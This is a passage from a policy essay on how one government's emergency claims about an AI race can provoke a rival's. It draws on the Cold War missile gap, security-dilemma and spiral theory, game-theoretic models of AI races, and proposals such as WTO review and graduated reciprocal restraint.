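Stalin would have averted or postponed a danger to everyone by accepting, and Truman would have learned more about Soviet intentions from a refusal than he did from the nods he received in January.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it used the same kind of rocket to launch the satellite Sputnik. A month later an American advisory panel warned in the Gaither Report of a "missile gap". By the summer of 1958 the Air Force and the CIA thought the Soviet Union would almost certainly have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps by 1959 if it made a crash effort. They expected thousands to follow later in the decade.

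American planners feared that a surprise attack with these missiles would destroy most of their bombers on the ground. The United States could not then have retaliated, so the Soviet Union would have had a decisive advantage and could have attacked or dictated terms.

Daniel Ellsberg worked on the problem at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force. *Are you really in a race?* quotes passages from his book that describe seventy-hour weeks spent reading secret studies among some of the cleverest people he had ever met. They believed they were trying to save the world and that almost nobody outside RAND understood the danger. Ellsberg and another young analyst did not join RAND's generous pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect.

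American satellites began to photograph the Soviet Union in August 1960, and by the autumn of 1961 the forecasts had proved far too high. Ellsberg recalled that the new intelligence showed four Soviet ICBMs, all at one site, compared with about forty American ones. The agencies' September 1961 estimate was higher, at 10 to 25 launchers, but still a small fraction of what they had predicted. By then the United States also had 96 missiles on submarines and about 600 heavy bombers.

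Ellsberg wrote that his fear had rested on an illusion. Khrushchev had lied when he boasted of turning out missiles like sausages. Ellsberg reasoned that the Soviet Union had had only one chance, from 1959 to 1962, to gain the power to disarm the United States with missiles, and had not made the effort. He therefore doubted that its leaders were pursuing world conquest as Hitler had.

This goes slightly beyond what the photographs showed. The first Soviet ICBM was huge, slow to prepare for launch and very expensive to deploy, so Khrushchev had practical reasons to wait for a better one. The small number of missiles proved that there had been no crash program, but not what Khrushchev would have done with a cheap and reliable missile. Ellsberg was still right that the emergency he had worked on for three years did not exist.

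It was the second such mistake in a few years. Between 1954 and 1957, American intelligence expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500 of its own. The Soviet Union had about thirty of its new M-4 bombers in 1956 and made only 93 in total.

*Are you really in a race?* estimates that the fear of a missile gap brought the development and stockpiling of ICBMs forward by about five years. Five years seems too long for development, because Eisenhower had given the first American ICBM top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik. The fear probably had more effect on how many missiles the United States built and how quickly. The buildup continued after officials knew there was no gap, and by 1967 the United States had deployed about a thousand Minuteman missiles, a newer ICBM.

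### Which claims drove which programs

The American hydrogen bomb program most likely sped up the Soviet one. The Soviet order to build the weapon came less than a month after Truman's announcement, and American tests later pointed Soviet physicists toward the two-stage design. But the American program probably did not cause the Soviet one, because Soviet physicists already had the idea and a promising design, and their government already wanted to know whether the weapon would work. The Soviet atomic test likewise sped up an American program that already existed on paper. The cautious conclusion is that American restraint would have delayed the Soviet hydrogen bomb, perhaps by a year or two, and that a test ban might have delayed it longer.

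Both countries were building missiles during the missile gap, but only the United States ran a crash program, so the American claim of an emergency did not cause or speed up a Soviet one. The Soviet Union's first missile test, Sputnik and Khrushchev's boasts sped up the American buildup, so Khrushchev helped create the American superiority he then faced.

It is harder to say how far American superiority drove the large Soviet buildup that began in the mid-1960s. *Are you really in a race?* suggests that the way Washington revealed its lead made matters worse. In October 1961, four days after Khrushchev withdrew an ultimatum over Berlin, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric announced in a speech that the United States was far ahead. The essay treats the largest nuclear test in history, which the Soviet Union carried out nine days later, as part of the response. But the speech cannot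 have caused the test, because Khrushchev had announced it on October 17, before Gilpatric spoke.

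## How one side's emergency claim can produce the other's

Khrushchev boasted about his missiles to frighten Americans, but a government that claims an emergency is usually addressing its own legislature, companies and voters. Foreign analysts hear the claim too and have to decide what it means for their own country.

Suppose an American president announces that China may soon build superintelligence and that the United States would not survive this as a free country. Congress and the companies believe him. The government shortens safety tests, speeds up permits for data centres and puts the leading laboratories under military secrecy. Analysts in Beijing see the construction, notice that American researchers have stopped publishing, and read speeches that name China as the enemy. They can't tell that fear motivated these measures, because a government that wanted to dominate China would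 have taken the same ones. They report that the American program threatens China's survival, and China's leaders make their own emergency claim and lift some of their own limits. American analysts then report that China is racing, which seems to confirm the president's warning.

The president now has evidence that he lacked when he made his claim. But he cannot tell whether China was already racing or started because of his claim, since nobody can observe what Beijing would have done if he had kept quiet. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton called this kind of pattern a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people make a false belief true by acting on it. The sequence could equally begin in Beijing, and it could stop at any step, for example if Congress refused the money or if Chinese analysts dismissed the speeches as electioneering.

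### The security dilemma

Two governments can get into this loop without either being aggressive. The political scientist John Herz explained why in 1950, when he introduced the term "security dilemma" for cases where steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. States have no higher government to protect them, so each acquires power to be safe from the others. This alarms the others, who prepare for the worst and acquire more power themselves. Herz thought uncertainty about one another's intentions was enough to cause this, whether people are peaceful or aggressive by nature.

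In 1978 Robert Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends mainly on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether a state can get the means to defend itself without also getting the means to attack. A fortress, for example, can't be used to invade a neighbor, so building one causes little alarm. The dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and the same weapons serve both purposes.

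If AI could give one country a decisive advantage, it would come close to the worst case, because no attacker could have a greater advantage. Defensive AI is also hard to tell from offensive AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that the civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. A satellite photograph of a data centre does not show whether the owners will use it to design medicines or cyberweapons.

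### Spirals and deterrence

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, recall that Cold War scholars drew opposite lessons from this kind of danger. Some believed that wars come from misunderstanding and mutual distrust, so the United States should reassure the Soviet Union. The usual example of this spiral model is the First World War. Others believed that wars come from aggressors who have not met enough resistance, so the United States should be tough. Defenders of this deterrence model usually cite Hitler.

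Jervis compared the two models in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) and thought the right one depends on what the other state wants. Threats lead a frightened state to arm, while concessions calm it. An expansionist state holds back when threatened and is encouraged by concessions.

The last step of the loop fits both the spiral and deterrence models. If China lifts its own limits after an American emergency claim, a spiral theorist will say that Beijing is afraid, while a deterrence theorist will say that Beijing was always ambitious and that American firmness came too late. Both can keep their explanations through several more rounds.

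The two models also differ on the effect of the original claim. On the deterrence view, an emphatic American declaration, with money behind it, might convince Beijing that it could not win and should not try. Economists call the two governments' actions strategic substitutes in this case, because toughness by one makes toughness less attractive to the other. In the spiral model, one side's toughness encourages the other's, which makes their actions strategic complements. An emergency claim can drive a race only if the actions are complements.

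American chip controls offer some evidence that one side's emergency claim can produce the other's. Since the United States imposed them in 2022, the Chinese Communist Party has called for "extraordinary measures" to make China self-sufficient in integrated circuits, among other things. But the controls also directly harmed China's economy, so they provide little evidence of how Beijing would react to an emergency claim alone.

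### Mirror images

In the summer of 1960 the American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who was born in Moscow and spoke Russian, travelled in the Soviet Union and talked with ordinary people. In 1961 he reported that their picture of the United States was a mirror image of the American picture of the Soviet Union. People in both countries believed that the other government was the aggressor, that it exploited and deceived its citizens, that most of them did not really support it, that it could not be trusted, and that its policy verged on madness.

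Bronfenbrenner also described how American schoolchildren explained photographs of Soviet roads lined with young trees. One thought the trees were meant to stop people from seeing what lay beyond the road. Another thought planting them made work for prisoners. The children said American roads had trees for shade or to keep down the dust. An intelligence analyst who already believes that China is racing for dominance may likewise see a sinister purpose in a new power line in Inner Mongolia.

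Two countries can hold similar images of each other even if one image is more accurate. The Soviet government, for example, did deceive its citizens. But an analyst who knows about mirror images has a reason to ask whether the same fact would worry him if he found it in his own country.

In their 2023 working paper *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky separate several kinds of uncertainty that can lead to conflict. Mistrust is uncertainty about what a rival wants or can do. Misperception comes from observing the rival's actions imperfectly. Misunderstanding concerns what each side believes about the other's beliefs, and may matter most for emergency claims. A president who knows his program is defensive may assume that Beijing knows it too. He will then see China's response as unprovoked.

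American statements about AI could easily lead China to claim an emergency of its own. In 2024, for example, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority", and hoped that this might lead to an "eternal 1991". Americans remember 1991 as the year the Cold War ended well, but the Chinese Communist Party remembers it as the year another ruling communist party lost its country. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites such language as a clear reason for China and Russia to worry about their security.

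### From words to measures

Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts extraordinary measures. Ole Wæver gave it that name, and he developed the theory in the 1990s with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde. They argue that calling something a matter of security is an act, much as making a promise is. The speaker tries to take the issue out of ordinary politics, where people bargain and weigh drawbacks, and asks for powers or exemptions that he could not otherwise get. The attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts it.

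A leader who claims an emergency needs support at home for the measures that follow, but the rival's reaction decides whether the cycle of emergency claims continues. The leader therefore has reason to alarm people at home and to reassure the rival. In 1947, when Truman wanted money from Congress for Greece and Turkey, Senator Arthur Vandenberg reportedly told him that he would have to scare hell out of the American people. A leader who takes such advice will choose the words most likely to alarm the rival as well.

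A speaker can also describe the emergency as a danger to all of humanity, as Senator Sanders did. Katzke and Futerman quote the political scientist Nathan Sears, who observed that anything that threatens humankind also threatens every nation, and asked why states so often fail to securitize such threats. One reason, Katzke and Futerman suggest, is that a government may think removing the danger to humanity would expose its own country to a more likely one. An emergency claim by either the United States or China would make that belief more plausible to the other's government.

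### A trust dilemma in numbers

In a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt, each side holds back as long as it expects the other to. The percentage chances of survival in this example are again invented.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States restrains itself** | US 95, China 95 | US 70, China 90 |
| **The United States races** | US 90, China 70 | US 85, China 85 |

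A country that races while the other holds back does slightly worse than it would if both held back, because it might lose control of its own system. Holding back while the other races is the worst outcome for a country.

Let *p* be a government's estimate of the chance that its rival will race. Restraint then gives the government a survival chance of 95(1 − *p*) + 70*p*, or 95 − 25*p*, percent. Racing gives it 90(1 − *p*) + 85*p*, or 90 − 5*p*, percent. The two are equal when 20*p* = 5, or *p* = 0.25, so the government should race if its estimate is above 25 percent.

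Suppose Beijing puts the chance that the United States will race at 15 percent. China then has a 91.25 percent chance of survival if it holds back and 89.25 percent if it races, so it holds back. The American president then declares an emergency. He is sincere about the danger, but he only wants powers in reserve and would still prefer that both countries hold back. Beijing can't know this and raises its estimate to 35 percent. Its chance of survival is now 86.25 percent if it holds back and 88.25 percent if it races, so it races. Once Washington sees this, it races too. Both countries end up with an 85 percent chance of survival instead of 95 percent, although neither has changed its aims or made a mistake in reasoning.

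Beijing could reasonably raise its estimate from 15 to 35 percent if a government that was going to race were about three times as likely to make such a declaration as one that was not. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. If it were about twice as likely, the estimate would still pass 25 percent. But if presidents were equally likely to make such declarations whether or not they meant to race, Beijing would learn nothing from one. It probably learns little from the yearly renewals of the emergency over investment in Chinese technology, because they have become routine.

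The declaration would not have changed Beijing's choice in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, where racing gave each country a better chance whatever the other did. Beijing would have raced whether it put the chance of an American race at 15 percent, 35 percent or zero. An official who thinks the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma will therefore see little harm in emergency claims. But if the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, his claim may start a race that could have been avoided.

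The 25 percent threshold depends on the invented numbers. If loss of control lowered the value of every outcome in which somebody races by another ten points, the threshold would rise to 50 percent, and the same declaration would not start a race. A government that understands the shared danger can therefore tolerate more doubt about its rival without racing.

Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma on the racers' own assumptions. If superintelligence could defeat the armed forces of a great power, it would be just as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. Gaining such an advantage suddenly would also require very rapid progress, leaving little time to work out how to control the system. Rivals who saw the advantage coming might go to war to prevent it. Even if all went well, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage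 over their fellow citizens that their country had over its rivals, which could end the democracy the race was supposed to protect.

They concede that a state might still race. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its country's survival will go ahead. It would hold back if its estimate for China were 5 percent, but a Chinese emergency claim could lead it to go ahead by raising that estimate above 10 percent.

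### When a small doubt is enough

Jervis thought governments get caught in spirals partly because they do not understand them. Baliga and Sjöström show that perfectly rational governments can get caught too, even when each is almost certain the other would prefer peace.

In the model, each of two governments decides whether to build a new weapon. Both get zero if neither builds. A government that does not build while the other does loses an amount *d*. One that builds alone gains a small amount, μ, but building also has a cost, *c*, which includes money, moral reluctance and neglected goals at home. Each government knows its own cost but not the other's. A government whose cost is below μ will build regardless of what the other does, though such committed racers can be very rare.

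For example, suppose a government's cost is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10, *d* is 12 and μ is 0.1. Only 1 percent of possible governments are then committed racers. But a 1 percent chance of losing 12 is enough to make every government with a cost below about 0.22 build as well. That raises the share that will build to 2.2 percent, which gives governments with costs up to 0.36 a reason to build. The share keeps rising, to 3.6 percent, 5.3 percent and 7.3 percent, and reaches 100 percent at the eighteenth step. These are steps in the two governments' reasoning, before either has built anything. Both are certain to build, although there is a 98 percent chance that neither is a committed racer.

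The process runs to the end if, for every possible cost *c*, multiplying *d* by the probability that the rival's cost is at most *c* gives at least *c*. It can stop early if governments with low costs are rare enough. It cannot start if one government's preferences are common knowledge, meaning that each side knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

The model gives a reason not to blame emergency claims for too much, because the two governments in the example above would race even if both stayed silent. A claim could still make matters worse by persuading the rival that governments like the speaker's have lower costs than it had thought. That might set off the process where it would otherwise have stopped.

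### Whether talk can help

If distrust causes the race, the obvious remedy is for each government to say that it does not want one. But every government would like its rival to disarm, whatever its own plans, so even a government set on racing would claim to be peaceful. These assurances might therefore seem worthless.

Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race need not be certain. In their solution, each government sends either a conciliatory message, Dove, or an aggressive one, Hawk. Governments with high costs of arming say Dove honestly. Committed racers, and others nearly as tough, also say Dove, but they are lying. Governments in between, which are fairly tough but would hold back if they were sure their rival would, say Hawk. If both say Dove, the peaceful governments do not arm. If one says Hawk and the other Dove, both arm. If both say Hawk, neither arms, because each has shown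 that it is not a committed racer. When committed racers are rare enough, the chance of an arms race can fall from certainty to almost zero.

The messages work only if both governments interpret them in exactly this way, and the model always has another solution in which they ignore each other's words. It would therefore be rash to conclude that Washington and Beijing should both declare emergencies. But the most belligerent speaker may not be the most dangerous one. Baliga and Sjöström's historical example is Hitler, who agreed in 1935 to keep his fleet to 35 percent of the size of Britain's and did not intend to honor the agreement. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire and later concluded successful arms control talks with it.

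Talk is useless in a prisoner's dilemma, and it does not help against false alarms from faulty warning systems.

People outside government can also use words to cause conflict. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, a later paper by Baliga and Sjöström, adds an extremist who sends a public message before the two sides act. If the sides' actions are strategic complements, a hawkish extremist can make both of them more aggressive and leave them worse off. If they are substitutes, he can't. A company executive or a senator who warns loudly of a race to superintelligence might have this effect without controlling a laboratory. Neither government would have to believe everything he said, only that the other might believe it.

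### Models of the AI race

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presented the first well-known formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete, and each chooses how careful to be, knowing that care will slow it down. The fastest team wins, and a disaster is more likely the less careful that team has been. The danger grows as the teams become more hostile to one another. It can also grow when they know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is only slightly behind has a strong reason to take less care. Revealing capabilities to a rival can therefore do harm in this model, unlike revealing preferences in Baliga and Sjöström's model, which helps.

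Armstrong and his co-authors assumed that a disaster could be no worse for a team than losing to its bitterest enemy. Later researchers dropped that assumption, which largely explains why they find more room for restraint.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose either a baseline pace of development or an accelerated one with less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI gets a reward *A*, and the other gets a smaller reward *B*. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has a chance *x*, less than one half, of finishing first. If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss *c* from the added danger of accidents, misuse and war.

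Accelerating against a country that does not is therefore worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in a trust dilemma, which the RAND researchers call a coordination game. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 16. With a cost of 10, both countries accelerate, but with a cost of 20, both can hold back if they trust each other. How much trust they need depends on the cost. With a cost of 20, a country should accelerate if it thinks the other is more than 20 percent likely to do so, and with a cost of 40, more than 60 percent.

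Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn smaller returns from AI until it does. Mutual restraint can then be stable even when the final prize would tempt both to race, provided that a country earns more before AGI arrives under mutual restraint than by accelerating alone. At the cost of 10, accelerating is worth 6 more than it costs when AGI arrives. Suppose that mutual restraint pays 1 more than accelerating alone in every earlier round. Mutual restraint is then stable if the chance that AGI arrives in a given round is 10 percent, but not if it is 20 percent.

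Walzer requires a supreme emergency to be imminent, so a government that seriously claims one has to say that the decisive moment is near. If its rival agrees, both have less reason to maintain mutually beneficial restraint, and a race may begin even though neither has become more hostile.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, answers an argument by the writer Hunter Ash. Ash points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them. If superintelligence is as dangerous as its critics believe, he argues, building it is the same as firing it, so a country that holds back cannot retaliate when the other defects. He thinks restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 percent. The teacher replies that the severity of the catastrophe also matters. If it would be nine times as bad as winning is good, the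 race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma once the chance of catastrophe passes 10 percent.

How bad it would be to lose the race makes no difference in that calculation. It doesn't change the type of game, but it does change how much trust the countries need. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent and each country is equally likely to win if both race. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should race once it puts the chance of the other racing above 56 percent. If losing is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 33 percent. Emergency claims are largely claims about how bad it would be to lose, so they can make a race more likely even when the game remains a trust dilemma.

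### Four worlds

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and five colleagues built a more detailed model in which two states either race or pause. Their choices depend on four variables: how far ahead the front-runner is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be relative to the value of a safe victory, and how uncertain the technology is. In the model, a state that pauses takes no risk of catastrophe, while a victory won by racing carries a 15 percent risk.

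The 15 percent figure is a judgment based on surveys. In the largest, of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Median estimates for extinction are often around 5 percent, and an earlier survey's estimate for a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 percent. None of these figures estimates the risk that a race would add.

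The variables produce four "worlds". The last column below adds what an emergency claim could do in each of them by changing expectations alone.

| World | Stable outcome | Effect of an emergency claim |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Little, since both fear catastrophe too much to race |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Can tip both into racing |
| Subversion | The front-runner pauses and the laggard races | Little, since the laggard is racing already |
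| Preemption | Both race | Little, since both are racing already |

The formulas in the paper's appendix give thresholds for two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with low uncertainty. Both race if a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Trust lies between these two thresholds. Subversion appears when one state is well ahead. For example, the front-runner might have an 88 percent chance of winning if both states made the same choice. The laggard then races while the front-runner pauses if a catastrophe would be roughly 1.4 to 3.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good.

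The word "pause" may mislead, because in the model one of the two states still wins, safely, when both pause. The choice is therefore between careful and reckless development. A true ban, under which nobody builds superintelligence, would have different payoffs. One state also always wins in the formulas, so what Roussel and colleagues describe as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible works more like luck in the contest.

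### Moving between worlds

The two countries would move from Preemption to Trust if their leaders came to believe that losing control would be much worse than they had thought, or if the winner could take less from the loser. When the winner's advantage falls from 100 to 70 percent, the lower threshold in the evenly matched case drops from 1.6 to about 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the threshold by almost the same amount, because sprinting is less attractive when luck decides more of the outcome. A secure nuclear deterrent, an agreement to share the benefits of AI or a frightening accident could each move the countries toward Trust.

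Emergency claims can push governments toward racing even if they don't change what each expects the other to do. When Trump wrote that whoever wins AI wins, he was in effect saying that the winner takes everything, which is the assumption most favorable to racing. If both governments believe this, they may race regardless of what they expect from each other, even where they could otherwise have trusted each other.

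Roussel and colleagues believe that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, so a pause may be closer to each state's self-interest than people assume. They cite the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the safety institutes that governments set up afterwards, and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future, but public worry has not yet moved American policy very far toward a pause.

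*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, reaches a similar conclusion by adding risks that accumulate over time. The growing dangers of misuse, misaligned systems and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

### What the models leave out

All the two-country models treat each country as a single player. Roussel and colleagues admit that an American party that wants to win the next presidential election may favor policies that hurt the country later. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments set the pace and companies follow, which is doubtful in the United States. If presidents exaggerate foreign threats to win elections, Chinese analysts who know this should give less weight to what presidents say. But companies might race even without an emergency, and Chinese analysts might mistake their haste for national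 policy.

The payoffs are guesses, and the results depend on them. If racing carried a 5 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 15 percent, Roussel and colleagues' lower threshold in the evenly matched case would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. A government that trusts its engineers and one that does not could therefore read the same paper and reach different conclusions about their situation. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risks and benefits alike, and Roussel and colleagues leave different beliefs about how bad a catastrophe would be for later work. Both models are therefore poorly suited to describing a government that changes its mind because of what its rival says.

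A more basic objection is that governments fear a rival's capabilities rather than its words. On this view, Chinese leaders count American chips and data centres and pay little attention to speeches, just as Truman in 1950 asked only whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. An emergency claim would then matter only through the measures that followed it, and China would react the same way if the United States ran the same program without saying anything alarming.

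The missile gap shows that words can cause fear even when few capabilities support them, as long as the other side can't check, though a speech that led to no new program would soon lose its effect. The military strategist Karl Mueller makes a similar point about AI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, so a country could be provoked to attack by the fear that a rival is about to gain the power to disarm it, even if no AI could do that. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when nobody knows how far anyone else has got. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer because it would shorten this period. Miles Brundage disagrees because he expects speed to make companies and governments cut corners.

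If Kreps is right about the uncertainty, words will matter more in an AI race than they did in the nuclear arms race once satellites could count missile silos. Satellites can also count data centres, but they can't show how capable the systems inside are or what the owners plan to do with them. A US president's stated reasons would then be some of the best evidence Beijing had.

### When a claim drives a race

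An emergency claim can start a race between two governments that would each hold back if sure the other would too. For this to happen, the rival must already be almost doubtful enough to race, and it must have reason to think the claim reveals what the government making it will do. A rival that can inspect the other's program directly relies much less on such claims.

American statements so far probably don't meet these conditions, because no crash program for superintelligence has followed them and China can still buy some advanced American chips. Beijing would learn far more if a president said that the nation's survival was at stake, put the leading laboratories under military control and stopped the chip sales in the same month. A similar combination in China would alarm Washington at least as much.

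No government knows exactly where its rival's threshold lies. In the invented example, if Beijing had put the chance of an American race at 5 percent, a president's emergency declaration would do no lasting harm, because the same evidence would raise that estimate only to about 14 percent. If Beijing had started at 15 percent, the declaration would set off a race. The president would be unlikely to know Beijing's initial estimate before making the declaration.

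## What could keep two emergency claims from feeding each other

A president who can't tell how close Beijing is to racing can still limit the damage his emergency claim might do. Some proposals restrict when a government may make such a claim, or let someone else judge it. Others try to make the rival less likely to respond with its own.

### Conditions on the claim

The narrow permission described earlier applies only after a rival has refused a fair offer of verifiable restraint. A government could publicly promise to observe that condition and to use only measures it would accept from the rival.

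An American president would publish what the United States was ready to stop, how China could confirm that it had stopped, what he wanted in return and when he needed an answer. If Beijing refused, he would list his emergency measures and state that the United States would not treat the same Chinese measures as aggression. He could easily say this about subsidies and laboratory secrecy, but hardly about sabotage. Shorter safety tests are a harder case because an accident in a Chinese laboratory could kill Americans, so if he wanted Beijing to test its systems thoroughly, he would have to keep testing his own.

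Human rights law already limits what governments may do in an emergency. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a government may suspend some rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. It must tell the other parties to the covenant what it has suspended and why. It may never suspend certain rights, such as the right not to be tortured. The United States ratified the covenant in 1992, while China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

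A British case suggests that judges find it easier to review the measures than the danger. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Britain suspended part of the right to liberty under the similar European convention to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In December 2004 its highest court ruled against the government. Most of the judges accepted that there was an emergency. But they could see, without second-guessing the intelligence services, that the government could hardly claim it strictly needed to lock up foreigners when it had not detained British suspects who posed the same threat.

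The condition about offering restraint is easier to evade, because a government can make an offer designed to be refused. If the United States were ahead, it could propose that both countries freeze their programs at once, which would make the American lead permanent. China could propose a limit that only American systems had reached. One test of a fair offer is whether the government making it would still sign if the two countries swapped positions. A limit slightly above the level of both countries' systems would pass this test more easily than a freeze.

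No court can hold either government to such a promise, and domestic checks are weak. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end the national emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. China's legislature does not vote against the Party's leaders. The conditions would still be useful if a government adopted them years in advance, because its rival could then treat a failure to make the offer as a warning.

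### Letting someone else judge

Trade law has gone unusually far in letting outsiders examine an emergency. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), signed in 1947, lets a country break its trade commitments in time of war or other "emergency in international relations". The country may take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests.

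The United States has long held that this exception is self-judging, meaning only the country invoking it can decide whether it applies. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained about American export controls, and the other members rejected the complaint. One delegate said that every country must be the final judge of its own security.

The first ruling on the question came from a panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which now administers the agreement. Ukraine had complained in 2016 that Russia was stopping Ukrainian goods from crossing Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia invoked Article XXI and denied that the panel could look any further. The United States had imposed sanctions on Russia for seizing Crimea, but it agreed with Russia about the law and told the panel that it could not review a country's judgment of its own security. That position was consistent, since the United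 States wanted the same freedom for itself.

In April 2019 the panel disagreed with both. It held that the existence of an emergency is a question of fact. Armed conflict counts, and so does a serious crisis or general instability in or around a country, but ordinary political and economic disputes do not. A country may largely decide what its essential security interests are, as long as it does so in good faith and its measures could plausibly protect them. Russia met these tests and won, because the conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency.

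The panel considered it irrelevant who had caused the emergency, so Russia could rely on the conflict that followed its own seizure of Crimea. If a panel applied the same reasoning to AI, a government whose program had frightened its rival into racing could cite the rival's racing as its own emergency. A body meant to stop emergency claims from feeding each other would have to ask who started the sequence, which is often what the two sides dispute most.

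The United States lost when panels reviewed its own claims. In 2018 Trump imposed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium on national security grounds, and China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained. Washington cited a worldwide glut of steelmaking capacity. In December 2022 the panel found that the glut was not an emergency in international relations, which had to be comparable to war in gravity. Later that month another panel, ruling on American labels for goods from Hong Kong, described such an emergency as a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between countries.

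The Biden administration rejected these rulings and kept the measures. In January 2023 it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. The rulings therefore never became binding.

China asked for WTO consultations about the American chip controls in December 2022. The United States replied that WTO dispute settlement was not suited to matters of national security, and more than two years later China had still not asked for a panel. A panel ruling in China's favour would have been of little use if Washington could appeal it to a body that didn't function. A strict ruling could also have hurt China, which has cited national security for its own export controls on gallium and germanium since 2023. Washington would have had another defence, because Article XXI covers trade that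 supplies a military establishment even without an emergency.

Under the standard in the Hong Kong ruling, neither country could have claimed an emergency over AI in the autumn of 2026, when their presidents were visiting each other and negotiating about tariffs. So an outside body can reach a useful conclusion without seeing secret intelligence. But the Russian case took two and a half years. If an intelligence explosion took months, a ruling would come too late unless the reviewers were already at work and had access to both programs.

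### Reassurance in small steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood thought one side could begin to reverse a spiral without waiting for an agreement. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he called his method graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. A government announces a series of conciliatory steps, invites the other side to respond, and carries out the early steps on schedule even if it gets no response. The other side must be able to check each step. Later steps can be bolder if it responds in kind. If it takes advantage, the government resists that move but keeps the offer open. Osgood insisted that no step should weaken the country's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack.

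In the trust dilemma described earlier, Beijing would have held back if it had put the chance of an American race below 25 percent. An American declaration raised its estimate to 35 percent, so it raced. Suppose Washington then takes a step that a government planning to race would be half as likely to take as one that was not. Beijing's estimate falls to about 21 percent, and holding back becomes its better choice again. An empty gesture would not change the estimate, because a government planning to race would make it just as readily.

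The usual example of one rival's restraint encouraging the other's is President Kennedy's speech of June 10, 1963, in which he said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. Within two months, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such tests. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later called this the Kennedy experiment. The speech's effect is hard to isolate, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev eight months earlier, and the Americans had just completed a large series of tests, so they gave up little by pausing.

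President George H. W. Bush took a bigger step in September 1991, when he announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and land bases around the world. Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar cuts eight days later. They did this without a treaty or inspections, and American officials later doubted that Russia had finished its part. A failed coup in Moscow that August had made both governments worry about losing control of Soviet warheads, and this shared fear made it much easier for them to reassure each other.

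Sharing safety research would be a natural first step on AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to give away any method that prevents it. As a precedent, they cite the American decision during the Cold War to share information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. They also recommend bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety. However, these steps reveal little about a country's plans, because even a government racing to superintelligence would want its rival's systems to stay under control. If Washington shares safety research, Beijing should not take that as strong evidence that the United States isn't racing.

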